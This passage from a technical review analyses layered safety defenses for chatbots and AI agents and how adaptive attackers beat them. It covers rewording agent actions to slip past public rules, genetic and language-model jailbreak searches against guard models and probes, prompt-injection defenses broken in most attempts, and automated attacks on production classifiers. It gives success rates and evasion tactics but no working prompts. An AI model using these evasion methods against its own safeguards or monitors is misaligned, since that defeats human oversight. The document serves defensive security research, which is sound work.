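Yang assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and writes the text of its actions. The AgentTrust rules are public, so this attacker could run them privately and reword an action until no rule matches it. The rule layer would then miss every action, leaving only the judge. Even if the rewording makes the actions no harder to judge, the combined miss rate for the rule layer and opus would rise from 1.25% to 10.5%, the rate for opus alone. Q can't be computed for these actions, because a member that catches nothing makes the formula zero divided by zero.

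The attacker can also target the judge, for example by adding text that makes the action look routine. Yang therefore warns developers who face adaptive attackers not to treat a value near 2 as protection against an attack aimed at the actions both members miss.

Rules that restrict what an action does may be harder to get around than rules that search its text. Rewording a bank transfer doesn't change the account that receives the money. Yang did not test such rules, but Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) did in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach. They tested Progent, which allows a tool call only if the tool's name and arguments fit a policy. A language model writes the policy and can loosen it during a task, so their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as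 a routine, already-approved step.

The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 25.8% of cases with no defense, in 4.2% with Progent under a standard attack, and in 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its mild wording made the agent less likely to obey. The test was also small, with one 7-billion-parameter model and eight user tasks in each of three applications. In one application, no attack worked even without a defense. The study did not include an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, which is the obvious way around such a check.

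Nobody seems to have run an adaptive attack on a rule layer and a judge together. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of check, but apparently not in combination. Its simulated customers try to talk a retail agent into breaking its policy, and they change tactics when it refuses. A deterministic check and a language model verifier reduced the agents' failures by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average. In some of those failures, the agent resisted the attack but then did not complete a legitimate request, so the figures don't directly measure breaches. The customers also never saw the policy and responded only to what the agent told them, so they are weaker attackers than someone who can test each action against the rules in advance.

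## Seven chatbot safeguards under two adaptive attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the kind of adaptive test on chatbot safeguards that is still missing for checks on agents. They attacked seven safeguards one at a time, measured how much their failures overlapped, and then attacked the combined stack. They could then compare the breach rate predicted from the separate measurements with the rate an attacker achieved against the stack.

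### The members and the attacks

The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot that refuses few requests. A second round used Llama-2-7b-chat, which is the same size and refuses far more. The 100 harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one. The table lists the safeguards in the order the stack applies them, with the share of prompts each blocked on Vicuna.

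| Member | How it works | Plain requests | Fixed suffix | Evolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Rejects prompts with a stretch of improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Rejects prompts with odd surface features | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mid-layer probe | Reads the chatbot's activity halfway through its layers | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the activity nearer the input | 21% | 0% | 0% |
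| Guard model | A separate model (Llama Guard 3) that classifies prompts and answers | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that nudge the chatbot to refuse | – | – | – |
| Perturbation aggregator | Garbles several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers | – | – | – |

The last two members change how the chatbot answers a prompt but never block it. Plain requests use the benchmark's own wording, and the fixed suffix is one machine-made string added to every request. The evolved prompts come from an adaptive search against each member. The likelihood filter stops every prompt with the suffix and none of the evolved ones, so its measured strength depends on which attack a tester picks.

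The first adaptive attack is a genetic search, which recombines the most successful fluent prompts and tries a median of 720 candidates per request. In the second, a language model reads the chatbot's replies and rewrites its own prompt, trying a median of 24 candidates. Both attacks use information about whether the member blocked a candidate. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times with different random seeds, so most of the figures below are based on 300 attempts. Searches against a member started from prompts produced by the search against the bare chatbot, so they built on more total searching. A member can therefore look slightly worse than no safeguard even if it didn't make the chatbot easier to attack.

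A language model that took no part in the search graded each answer five times against a rubric, and the majority grade counted. It refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 answers, and a second grading model from another developer judged 167 of those to be breaches. Counting the ungraded answers as failed attacks would have understated the genetic search's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most members.

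The genetic search got a harmful answer from Vicuna without safeguards in 74% of attempts, compared with 7% for the plain requests. With five of the seven safeguards, the search still succeeded in 72% to 75% of attempts. The aggregator lowered the success rate to 65%, and the guard model lowered it to 3%.

### How often two attacks agree when there is no safeguard

When Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the results of the separate attacks, the fifteen pairs of members that exclude the guard model had phi values between 0.488 and 0.646. To find out how much of this high correlation came from something other than a weakness shared by the safeguards, they also correlated the three runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguard. The correlations between those runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620.

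When two runs each succeed on 74% of requests, a phi of 0.620 means that both succeed on about 67 of 100 requests, whereas independent runs would both succeed on about 55. Each run also succeeds on about 7 requests where the other fails.

Five of the fifteen pairs scored above 0.620, the highest by only 0.026. The three control figures span 0.094, and the typical confidence interval for a pair is 0.343 wide, so these data can't distinguish any pair from two runs against no safeguard. When the control used only two runs, its score was higher and no pair exceeded it, so a control based on a single pair of runs would be unreliable.

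This result was almost inevitable for most of the pairs, because five of these six safeguards barely changed how often the attack succeeded. Two safeguards that did nothing would have an expected phi of 0.620.

The aggregator did change it, and its phi with the other members was lower, between 0.488 and 0.553. But the aggregator's own three runs agreed with one another even less, at 0.421, so the low scores could reflect noisier results rather than diversity, perhaps because the aggregator garbles prompts at random.

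Pairs that included the guard model had the lowest scores, from 0.014 to 0.110, but these are misleading too, because phi can be low even when overlap is complete. When one member of a pair lets through 3% of attacks and the other 72%, phi cannot exceed about 0.11. The guard and the likelihood filter scored 0.110, roughly the maximum, so practically every request that got past the guard also got past the filter, as with the nested pair in the invented examples.

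An earlier version of the study, posted in August 2026, reported a phi of 0.75 for the two probes. Alotaibi and Ahmed have since acknowledged a defect in that version. Different searches shared a stream of random numbers, so two members that blocked nothing could replay the same search and appear to fail together.

### Separating the members from the requests

Two runs against no safeguard agree largely because some requests are easier than others, the same effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. To estimate its size, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a *random-intercept model* to all the results:

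$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{breach}) = \alpha_d + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The logit converts a probability into log odds, so that separate effects can be added. The term α_d measures how easy member d is to beat. The random intercept u_i measures how easily request i gets a harmful answer, whichever member is in place. A large σ means requests differ a lot in difficulty.

The fitted σ was 2.73. For a member that lets through 74% of attempts overall, this implies that a request of average difficulty succeeds almost nine times in ten, and one that is one standard deviation harder succeeds only about one time in three. The request accounts for 69% of the variance, calculated as σ²/(σ² + π²/3), where π²/3 is the variance of the remaining noise on this scale.

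In this model, members fail independently on any given request, so any correlation it predicts comes from request difficulty alone. It predicts an average phi of 0.487 for the fifteen pairs, so difficulty accounts for about 83% of the measured average of 0.585. A simpler method, which corrects each pair for how often each request succeeded against bare Vicuna, lowers the measured average to 0.171 and so removes 71% of the association.

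Whatever causes the overlap, the members are still not independent. More attacks get past both members of a pair than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. Among the six members other than the guard, a chance-corrected measure of agreement averaged 0.58, whereas independent members would score 0. The comparison with the control shows only that this experiment can't trace the overlap to particular pairs of safeguards.

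Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a different explanation. All seven members protect the same chatbot, and if its safety training is shallow, a prompt that gets around the training might also be hard for every member to handle. Their results can be explained without this, but don't rule it out. To test it, researchers would have to keep the members fixed and change the chatbot. If the explanation is right, deeper safety training should lower the correlations.

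### The same prompts for every member

To measure same-input overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from one run of eight genetic searches, seven against the members and one against Vicuna with no safeguard. They gave all 800 prompts to every member and to bare Vicuna.

| Member | Prompts blocked | Vicuna's own answer returned | Phi with no safeguard | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
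| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 793 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Mid-layer probe | 30 | 770 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked nothing. Both passed along Vicuna's own answer to all 800 prompts, so the phi of 1.000 between them, which would normally mean that they share every blind spot, only compares Vicuna with itself. The token-anomaly filter and the mid-layer probe blocked almost nothing.

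Alotaibi and Ahmed could recognize this only because they had also scored Vicuna without a safeguard on the same prompts. For 18 of the 21 pairs, phi was within 0.040 of a simpler number, the lower of the two safeguards' correlations with unguarded Vicuna. The pairwise score therefore added almost nothing to a measure of how active each safeguard was.

The mid-layer probe blocked 89% of the plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts evolved against it. The probe blocks prompts that score above −5.2, and the highest score among the 300 was −10.5, so none came close to being blocked. A defender who computed the probe's diversity on plain requests would have measured the errors of a working detector, but an adaptive attacker can make the probe inactive.

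The early-layer probe seems to have been a weak detector from the start. It separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so it probably learned to detect topic as much as harm.

One pair, the aggregator and the mid-layer probe, showed a hint of useful diversity. Prompts evolved against the aggregator succeeded 74% of the time on bare Vicuna but only 59% of the time behind the probe. For prompts from every other search, the probe changed the success rate by about one point at most. This pair also had the lowest phi of the fifteen, and correcting for difficulty reduced that phi to 0.002. A defender choosing by diversity score would have picked this pair, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not include it in the four pairs they attacked as stacks.

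### Attacking the assembled stack

The predicted breach rate for a stack is the share of requests on which every member failed when attacked alone. For a pair, this equals the joint-miss formula's result when phi is calculated from the separate attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the genetic search against the assembled stacks.

| Stack | Phi | Predicted | Best member alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
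| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 0.604 | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 0.646 | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Mid-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 0.629 | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 0.525 | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Six members, no guard | – | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven | – | 2% | 3% | 2% |

For the first five stacks, the attack succeeded 7 to 10 percentage points more often than predicted. Each gap was statistically significant over the 300 attempts and had the same sign in all three runs.

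Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between members that separate tests can't detect. For the pairs, however, chance variation between searches is enough to explain it. Two attack runs with no safeguard each succeed on 74% of requests, but both succeed on only about 67%. A defender who stacked two members that did nothing would predict a breach rate of about 67% and get 74%, a gap as large as those measured. The prediction is too low because it counts only requests on which two separate searches both succeed, while the attacker has to succeed only once.

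Luck matters even more with six members. Under the random-intercept model, six separate searches against no safeguard would all succeed on only about half of the requests. So the predicted rate of 47% for the six members is roughly what six useless members would produce. The measured 57% is more credible evidence that they gave some protection.

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The pair with the lowest phi also had the lowest breach rate, but only because it included the aggregator, the strongest member of any of the pairs. The four phi values cover a narrow range, and pairing produced no gain for a diversity score to predict.

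The six-member stack improved on its best member by about 7 percentage points, although the confidence intervals overlap. With all seven members, the attack succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts, compared with a predicted 5. It succeeded 9 times against the guard alone. These counts are too small to show whether the other six members helped.

In the August version of the study, Alotaibi and Ahmed had found the opposite for the six-member stack. The breach rate predicted from separate attacks was 19%, but a direct search found no prompt that passed all six members. They had set each threshold on the same harmless prompts they used to test for false refusals, which made the token-anomaly filter much stricter. Setting the thresholds on unrelated text raised that filter's own breach rate from 35% to 64%. This change may account for much of the reversal, but the August search may also have missed prompts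 that existed. Alotaibi and Ahmed warned in that version that one failed search did not prove that no such prompt existed.

### What the stack refuses

For harmless prompts, overlap between members is an advantage. A user loses one answer if two members wrongly reject the same question, but two answers if each wrongly rejects a different one. Diversity that improves security can therefore make a chatbot less useful.

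Bare Vicuna refused 8 of the 100 harmless requests. The refusal rate was also 8% with either text filter, but rose to 26% with the guard model and 39% with the refusal-priming prompt. Sixty of the requests were refused by at least one member when the members were tested separately, so the predicted refusal rate for the stack is 60%. If the members' refusals were independent, the predicted rate would be 81%.

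The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no member had refused on its own. Interactions within the stack must have contributed here, because these figures involve no search, so luck in the search can't explain them. The priming prompt and the aggregator together cause refusals that neither causes alone. On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals, separate measurements predicted that the stack would refuse 90%, but it refused 99.5% (398 prompts).

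The guard model alone stopped 97% of the genetic search's attempts and refused 26% of the harmless requests. Adding the other six members more than tripled refusals of harmless requests and prevented at most two more breaches in 300 attempts. Those six without the guard did worse still, refusing 82% of harmless requests and letting through 57% of attacks.

### A second attacker

The second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, changes which member looks best.

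| Member | Genetic search | Language-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Mid-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |

Most of the rates are much lower in the second column, which isn't surprising because the language-model attack tried only a thirtieth as many candidates as the genetic search. But it beat the guard model six times as often, which trying fewer candidates can't explain. Of the attempts that got past the guard, 55 succeeded only with the language-model attack, 6 only with the genetic search and 3 with both.

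Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to the kind of prompt each attack produces. The genetic search recombines sentences that frame the request, and the guard flags the result as a jailbreak attempt. The attacking model rewords the request itself until the guard classifies it as harmless.

They add that the guard is still of some use, since 81% of the second attack's attempts failed against it. But 78% also failed against Vicuna alone, so Vicuna's own refusals may account for most of those failures. The two figures come from separate searches, and the search against the guard had a head start, so the guard may have stopped more attempts than the three-point difference suggests.

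The refusal-priming prompt seemed useless against the genetic search but was the strongest member against this attack. A defender who tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt. Results from the second attack favor the opposite choice, although the priming prompt might do worse if that attack had a larger budget.

The second attack did confirm the result about pairs. Its runs against bare Vicuna agreed at an average phi of only 0.296, and the highest of the fifteen pairs exceeded that average by 0.030. Adjusting for difficulty removed 48% of the average association, compared with 71% under the genetic search.

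The whole-stack results above come from the genetic search. The 2% breach rate for all seven members depends almost entirely on the guard, so it could be considerably higher against an attacker who rewords requests.

### A second chatbot

Llama-2-7b-chat was much harder to break than Vicuna. With no safeguard, the genetic search succeeded in about 15% of attempts on Llama and 74% on Vicuna. The three control correlations on Llama were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too far apart to serve as a baseline for any pair. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had stopped after two runs, no pair would have exceeded the control of 0.504, and the Vicuna result would have seemed confirmed. Controlling for difficulty removed only 34% of the average association on Llama.

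None of the 300 attempts got past the full stack, so that result could not be usefully compared with the prediction. With the guard removed, the search got past the remaining six members in 6.3% of attempts, compared with 1.3% predicted and 5.3% for the best member alone. As on Vicuna, measuring the members separately made the six-member stack look safer than it was.

A high block rate on attack prompts is weak evidence that a member contributes anything. On this target, the mid-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, compared with 30 on Vicuna, but its phi with no safeguard was 0.965 because almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked fewer prompts (295), but its phi was only 0.520, so it was stopping prompts that would have worked.

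The aggregator even appeared to make Llama-2 easier to attack. The search succeeded in 50% of attempts against the aggregator, compared with 15% against Llama-2 with no safeguard. Most of that difference came from the prompts, because the search had to find ones that still worked after garbling. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave one run's prompts to the bare chatbot, 42% succeeded there too. The 15% figure therefore understates what this attacker could do against an unprotected chatbot.

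On those same prompts, 53% succeeded with the aggregator. The 11-point difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but the aggregator could in principle make attacks more successful. It relies on garbling to break an attack, so that most copies of the prompt get a refusal. If garbling disturbs the chatbot's tendency to refuse, most copies may get a harmful answer, and the aggregator will return one of them. On Vicuna, by contrast, the aggregator clearly helped, cutting success from 76% to 54% on the prompts evolved against the bare chatbot.

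Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that diversity, like strength, depends on the combination of stack, attacker and target, so a phi measured with one combination may not hold when any of the three changes. They advise defenders to name the attacker when reporting a diversity score, and to treat a score from a weak attacker as an upper limit on the stack's diversity.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, got much better results from stacking on the same 100 requests. They combined five guard models with a safety reminder added to the prompt, which reduced attack success by an average of 97.4% across five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They chose those attacks for their success against undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defenses. Their stack also contained stronger defenses, so the attacker is not the only difference between the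 two studies.

Even under these attacks, there was some overlap between defenses. Two guard models that screen answers reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% separately and by 83.7% together. If they failed independently, the combined reduction would be about 90%, though this comparison is rough because each figure averages several attacks.

### How far the results reach

Both chatbots have about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current models. All the attacks used a single message, so the study does not cover an attacker who works toward a harmful answer over a conversation. It also does not cover an attacker who switches freely between strategies, which would be stronger than either attack alone. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* points out that only one of the seven safeguards is a language model judge and none is a set of handwritten rules. The study therefore does not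 test the pairing that overlapped least in Yang's data on agents.

The grading is accurate enough for the largest effects but not for small differences between pairs. One of the researchers labeled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdict, most of them chosen because the grader had been inconsistent or had refused to judge. The researcher and the grader agreed on 79% of a small sample where the grader's five judgments had been unanimous, but on 56%, no better than chance, where the judgments had split. The researcher found more breaches than the automated graders, 494 compared with 402, so the true breach rates may be higher than reported. Using the researcher's labels lowered the control from 0.620 to 0.594 and left no pair above it.

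Strong safeguards are harder to study this way, because phi is undefined when a member never fails and unstable when one rarely fails. If two members each miss one attack in a thousand and their errors are independent, a defender would need about ten million attacks to see ten joint misses. Luo and Han had a similar problem in trial runs on the leading commercial models, where attacks succeeded too rarely to compare defenses.

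Anthropic's production safeguards are an extreme case because Cunningham and colleagues report only one high-risk vulnerability, too few to show a pattern of joint failures. Such low counts also depend on who is attacking. Against the earlier system with two classifiers, no participant in the company's bounty program found one jailbreak that drew answers to every target question at close to full detail. However, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

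## Published language model defenses retested by adaptive attackers

Most published defenses for language models have never been tested against attackers as capable as those experts. Their designers usually try a fixed list of attack prompts or run an existing search method without adapting it to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve such defenses with methods tuned to each one. Most of the twelve had stopped almost all attacks in their originally reported tests, but most failed against more than 90% of the new attacks.

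### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

Some of these defenses aim to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The others aim to stop *prompt injection*, where an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of search. The first follows gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding its successes. The third is an evolutionary search in which a language model varies the most promising prompts, and the fourth is a competition among human attackers. For each defense, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The evolutionary search could query its target up to 800 times per task, and the trained model had 32 sessions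 of five attempts per case.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Protect AI | 90% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
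| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | About the same as with no defense |

The rates come from different benchmarks and protected models, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

The table omits systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, which prevents planted instructions from changing the steps it takes. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because the attack was bound to fail on most of their tasks. They add that such systems suit only a limited range of work, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next.

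Each row describes a single defense around a model, so the table gives only indirect evidence about stacked defenses. Two defenses that each fail 95% of the time could in principle fail on different inputs. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking detectors does not solve the problem and that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, but their tables include no results for combined detectors.

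### Some two-member stacks in the results

Nasr and colleagues did test a smaller kind of stack. They attacked the open model Llama 3.3 and MetaSecAlign, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection, each with and without an added check. When the trained model sits behind a check, an attack has to get past both.

| Added check | Fixed attack: ordinary model | Fixed attack: trained model | Search: ordinary model | Search: trained model | Median queries, ordinary and trained |
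|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 5% | 100% | 96% | 14 and 37 |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 4% | 99% | 95% | 22 and 53.5 |
| Protect AI | 31% | 6% | 94% | 94% | 22 and 61 |
| Model Armor | 33% | 4% | 82% | 82% | 22 and 70 |
| MELON | 23% | 0% | 95% | 84% | 13 and 77 |
| PIGuard | 1% | 0% | 61% | 64% | 45 and 93 |

The training cuts the fixed attack's success rate behind Model Armor from 33% to 4%, but it makes no difference there against the search. Its largest reduction in the search's success rate behind any check is 11 percentage points, with MELON. The search ran once on each of about 80 tasks, so gaps of a few points mean little.

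MELON and the trained model would also have had an excellent diversity score. On the fixed attack, each missed some cases that the other caught, and nothing got past both, so Q would be −1. That score would rest on only about four attacks that beat the trained model, and if the two defenses failed independently, only about one attack would be expected to beat both. Still, a defender who trusted the score would have expected nearly complete protection from a pair that the search beat 84% of the time.

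The second member slowed the attacker down. Successful searches typically needed two to six times as many queries against the trained model as against the ordinary one, though the median was always below 100.

Results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, show why a test needs an undefended control. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defense, so any defense would have looked perfect. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks with no defense, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard. PIGuard therefore helped, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed, from 72% to 54% for GPT-5 Mini and from 74% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

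### What human attackers added

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges without being told whether a defense was present, and together they beat them all. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the tasks. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69% within its 800 queries. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people try. The search had only one run per task, and Nasr and colleagues expect that it would have done considerably better with several independent runs.

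The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defense in a contest like this, because it depends on who keeps submitting, and the scoring rewarded people for shortening prompts that already worked. For one version of Gemini, 12.8% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 32.5% succeeded behind the Protect AI detector, although the detector is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

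### Eight defenses and attacks that transferred poorly

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test earlier, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, attacking eight defenses to which they had full access. They used 100 test cases and two agents built on small open models. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. One agent had seemed fairly safe, since ordinary injections worked on it only 9% of the time even without a defense.

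The defenses caught different attacks. A filter for improbable text flagged 65% of machine-optimized injections but none of the ordinary ones, while a trained detector flagged 61% of the ordinary ones. When the attack took the trained detector into account, its detection rate fell to 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.

Zhan and colleagues also tested each attack against the defenses it wasn't built for. In most cases, the attack built for a defense worked best against it, by a large margin for the strongest defenses. They suggest that combining defenses, for example all three of their detectors, could give stronger protection, and they leave attacks on such combinations to future work. Low transfer makes combinations attractive, but as with the image detectors of 2017, it doesn't show that a joint attack would be hard.

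### One attempt compared with fifteen

Both studies compare a fixed attack with a different, stronger one, so they can't show how much of the increase came from adapting. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, comes closer to measuring this. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 21 scenarios, such as keeping a secret or judging a document fairly. The attacker got up to 15 rounds and saw every earlier reply, while the defender started afresh each time.

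| Defender | Breached in the first round | Breached within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15. Repetition alone could have caused some of the increase, so in three scenarios Jain and colleagues removed the attacker's memory of its earlier attempts. With the same 15 tries, the attacker succeeded in none of 36 contests without memory, compared with 13 of 36 with it. In these scenarios, at least, adaptation contributed much more to the attacker's success than repetition did.

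The defenders had different weaknesses. In a scenario about protecting a secret, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. In one about false claims of authority, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, 67% worked again on the same model but only 12% worked on another. Transfer between models was uneven, since attacks made against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 replays and attacks made against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

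Nobody in the study searched for an input that would get past two models together, though a developer might reasonably conclude that Opus and Gemini should check each other's work.

Some defenses helped against this adaptive attacker. Across six scenarios, adding one paragraph that told the defender which part of its input to trust cut breaches from 110 to 70 in 270 contests. The paragraph stopped every recorded breach in the scenario about false authority but none in the scenario about secrets.

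### A probe combined with a classifier

Anthropic's production safeguard is a rare case with both a measured correlation between two members and red-teaming results for their combination. Cunningham and colleagues infer from the probe's lower correlation with the classifier that the two make more independent errors than a pair of classifiers would. That is plausible, but a lower correlation can still be high. The correlation also reflects how similarly the members rank attacks, not how often both miss the same attack, though the two are related. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each averaged pair on the same attacks they used to score it, although equal weights did almost as well.

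In the deployed system, the probe reads every exchange and passes only those that score above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, to the classifier. The system then averages the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is high enough. This is not a stack in the sense used here. An attack that stays below the probe's threshold never reaches the classifier. Anthropic makes this difficult by setting the threshold so low that the probe passes on about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses.

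Red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the combination, and it took 30 hours to find. None of them found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight target questions in reasonable detail, despite rewards of up to $35,000. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier single-classifier version.

It is harder to say that the new system was more robust than its predecessors. The oldest of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities found in 695,000 attempts. If the new system were no more robust than that one, the roughly 198,000 attempts on it would still find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time.

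### Newer tests of deployed safeguards

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a later automated attack by the UK's AI Security Institute on two production safeguards, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens inputs to GPT-5. The institute scored answers to harmful questions by their technical detail. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with some basic prompting, using 660,000 queries that cost about $330. Against OpenAI's, the average score reached 75.6% with 800,000 queries that cost about $210. These figures exclude months of research. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier human red-teaming, only one attack on Anthropic's system had fully succeeded. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

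McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that fixed attacks breached a layered pipeline 0% of the time, while an attack aimed at the pipeline's parts breached it 71% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more layers of defense. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, monitors its internal activity while it answers, scans some conversations for unsafe output, and looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. It also spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in an area. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, describing the system card, reports that the UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks it received before release. In September 2026, OpenAI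 reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly more robust to jailbreaks.

These tests show that capable attackers can get past several layers of defense. None of them reports a diversity score for the layers alongside the outcome, so they can't show whether a more diverse set would have held out longer.

### How to test an assembled stack

A defender has to attack the whole stack of defenses, as users will encounter it, to know how it will hold up. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, and testing each defense separately would not reveal those bugs. OpenAI's main jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 ran on the model without its full safeguards, so by the company's own description it measures one layer.

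Testing the parts of a stack is still useful for finding its weak points. OpenAI let the UK institute's testers switch off selected safeguards for this purpose. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that giving government testers its classifiers' scores helped them refine their attacks.

Defenses need to be tested with more than one kind of search. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the thirteen image defenses they studied that no single strategy would have beaten them all. For chatbots, the guard model that stopped nearly everything from one search let through six times as much from another. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests.

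Testers also need to show that each search has stopped improving. Nasr and colleagues saw most of their searches level off after 100 to 200 queries. But a search that levels off may only be stuck, as restarts showed for the image ensembles. A better check is to repeat the search from new starting points until the set of beaten requests stops growing. The rates in *Adaptive Adversaries* were still climbing when the contests ended, so they are lower limits on what the same attackers could do.

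Testers should run the same search against the bare model, with the same budget and more than once. Without that control, a tester would have credited every defense around GPT-5 Mini with stopping an attack that never worked even without a defense. Nasr and colleagues also warn that automated graders can be fooled, sometimes by the search that is optimizing for their scores, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

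A breach rate means little without the attacker's budget, so the report should give the number of queries, the running cost, the time people spent, and whether the attacker saw scores, verdicts or only final answers. It should also record what a successful attack gained, since one jailbreak may get a single answer while another may work across a whole field. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that considers this breadth, how much the attacker gains, and how easy the method is to find and use.

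### Attackers with limits

Developers can fairly reply that no attacker has unlimited time and access. Nasr and colleagues explicitly set out to learn whether each defense could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. A company deciding whether to release a product cares about both, and a defense that stops casual attackers is worth having. If an attacker gets only a few tries, the miss rate on ordinary attacks may be a fair guide to how often a defense will fail, and adding a second defense that misses different attacks helps.

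Query limits matter most against long searches. A cap of a few thousand queries per account would make an attack that needs 660,000 queries much harder to run, but it would do little against the searches in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries.

A defender can also hide which member blocked a request, or return the same refusal whatever the reason. The attacker then can't easily work on one member at a time. In the contests without memory, attackers who learned nothing from failure never won, which suggests that hiding this information could help a lot. But the attacker can still learn whether a request was blocked. The UK institute's attack used only that information and still succeeded, though it needed far more queries than attackers did in tests that gave them scores.

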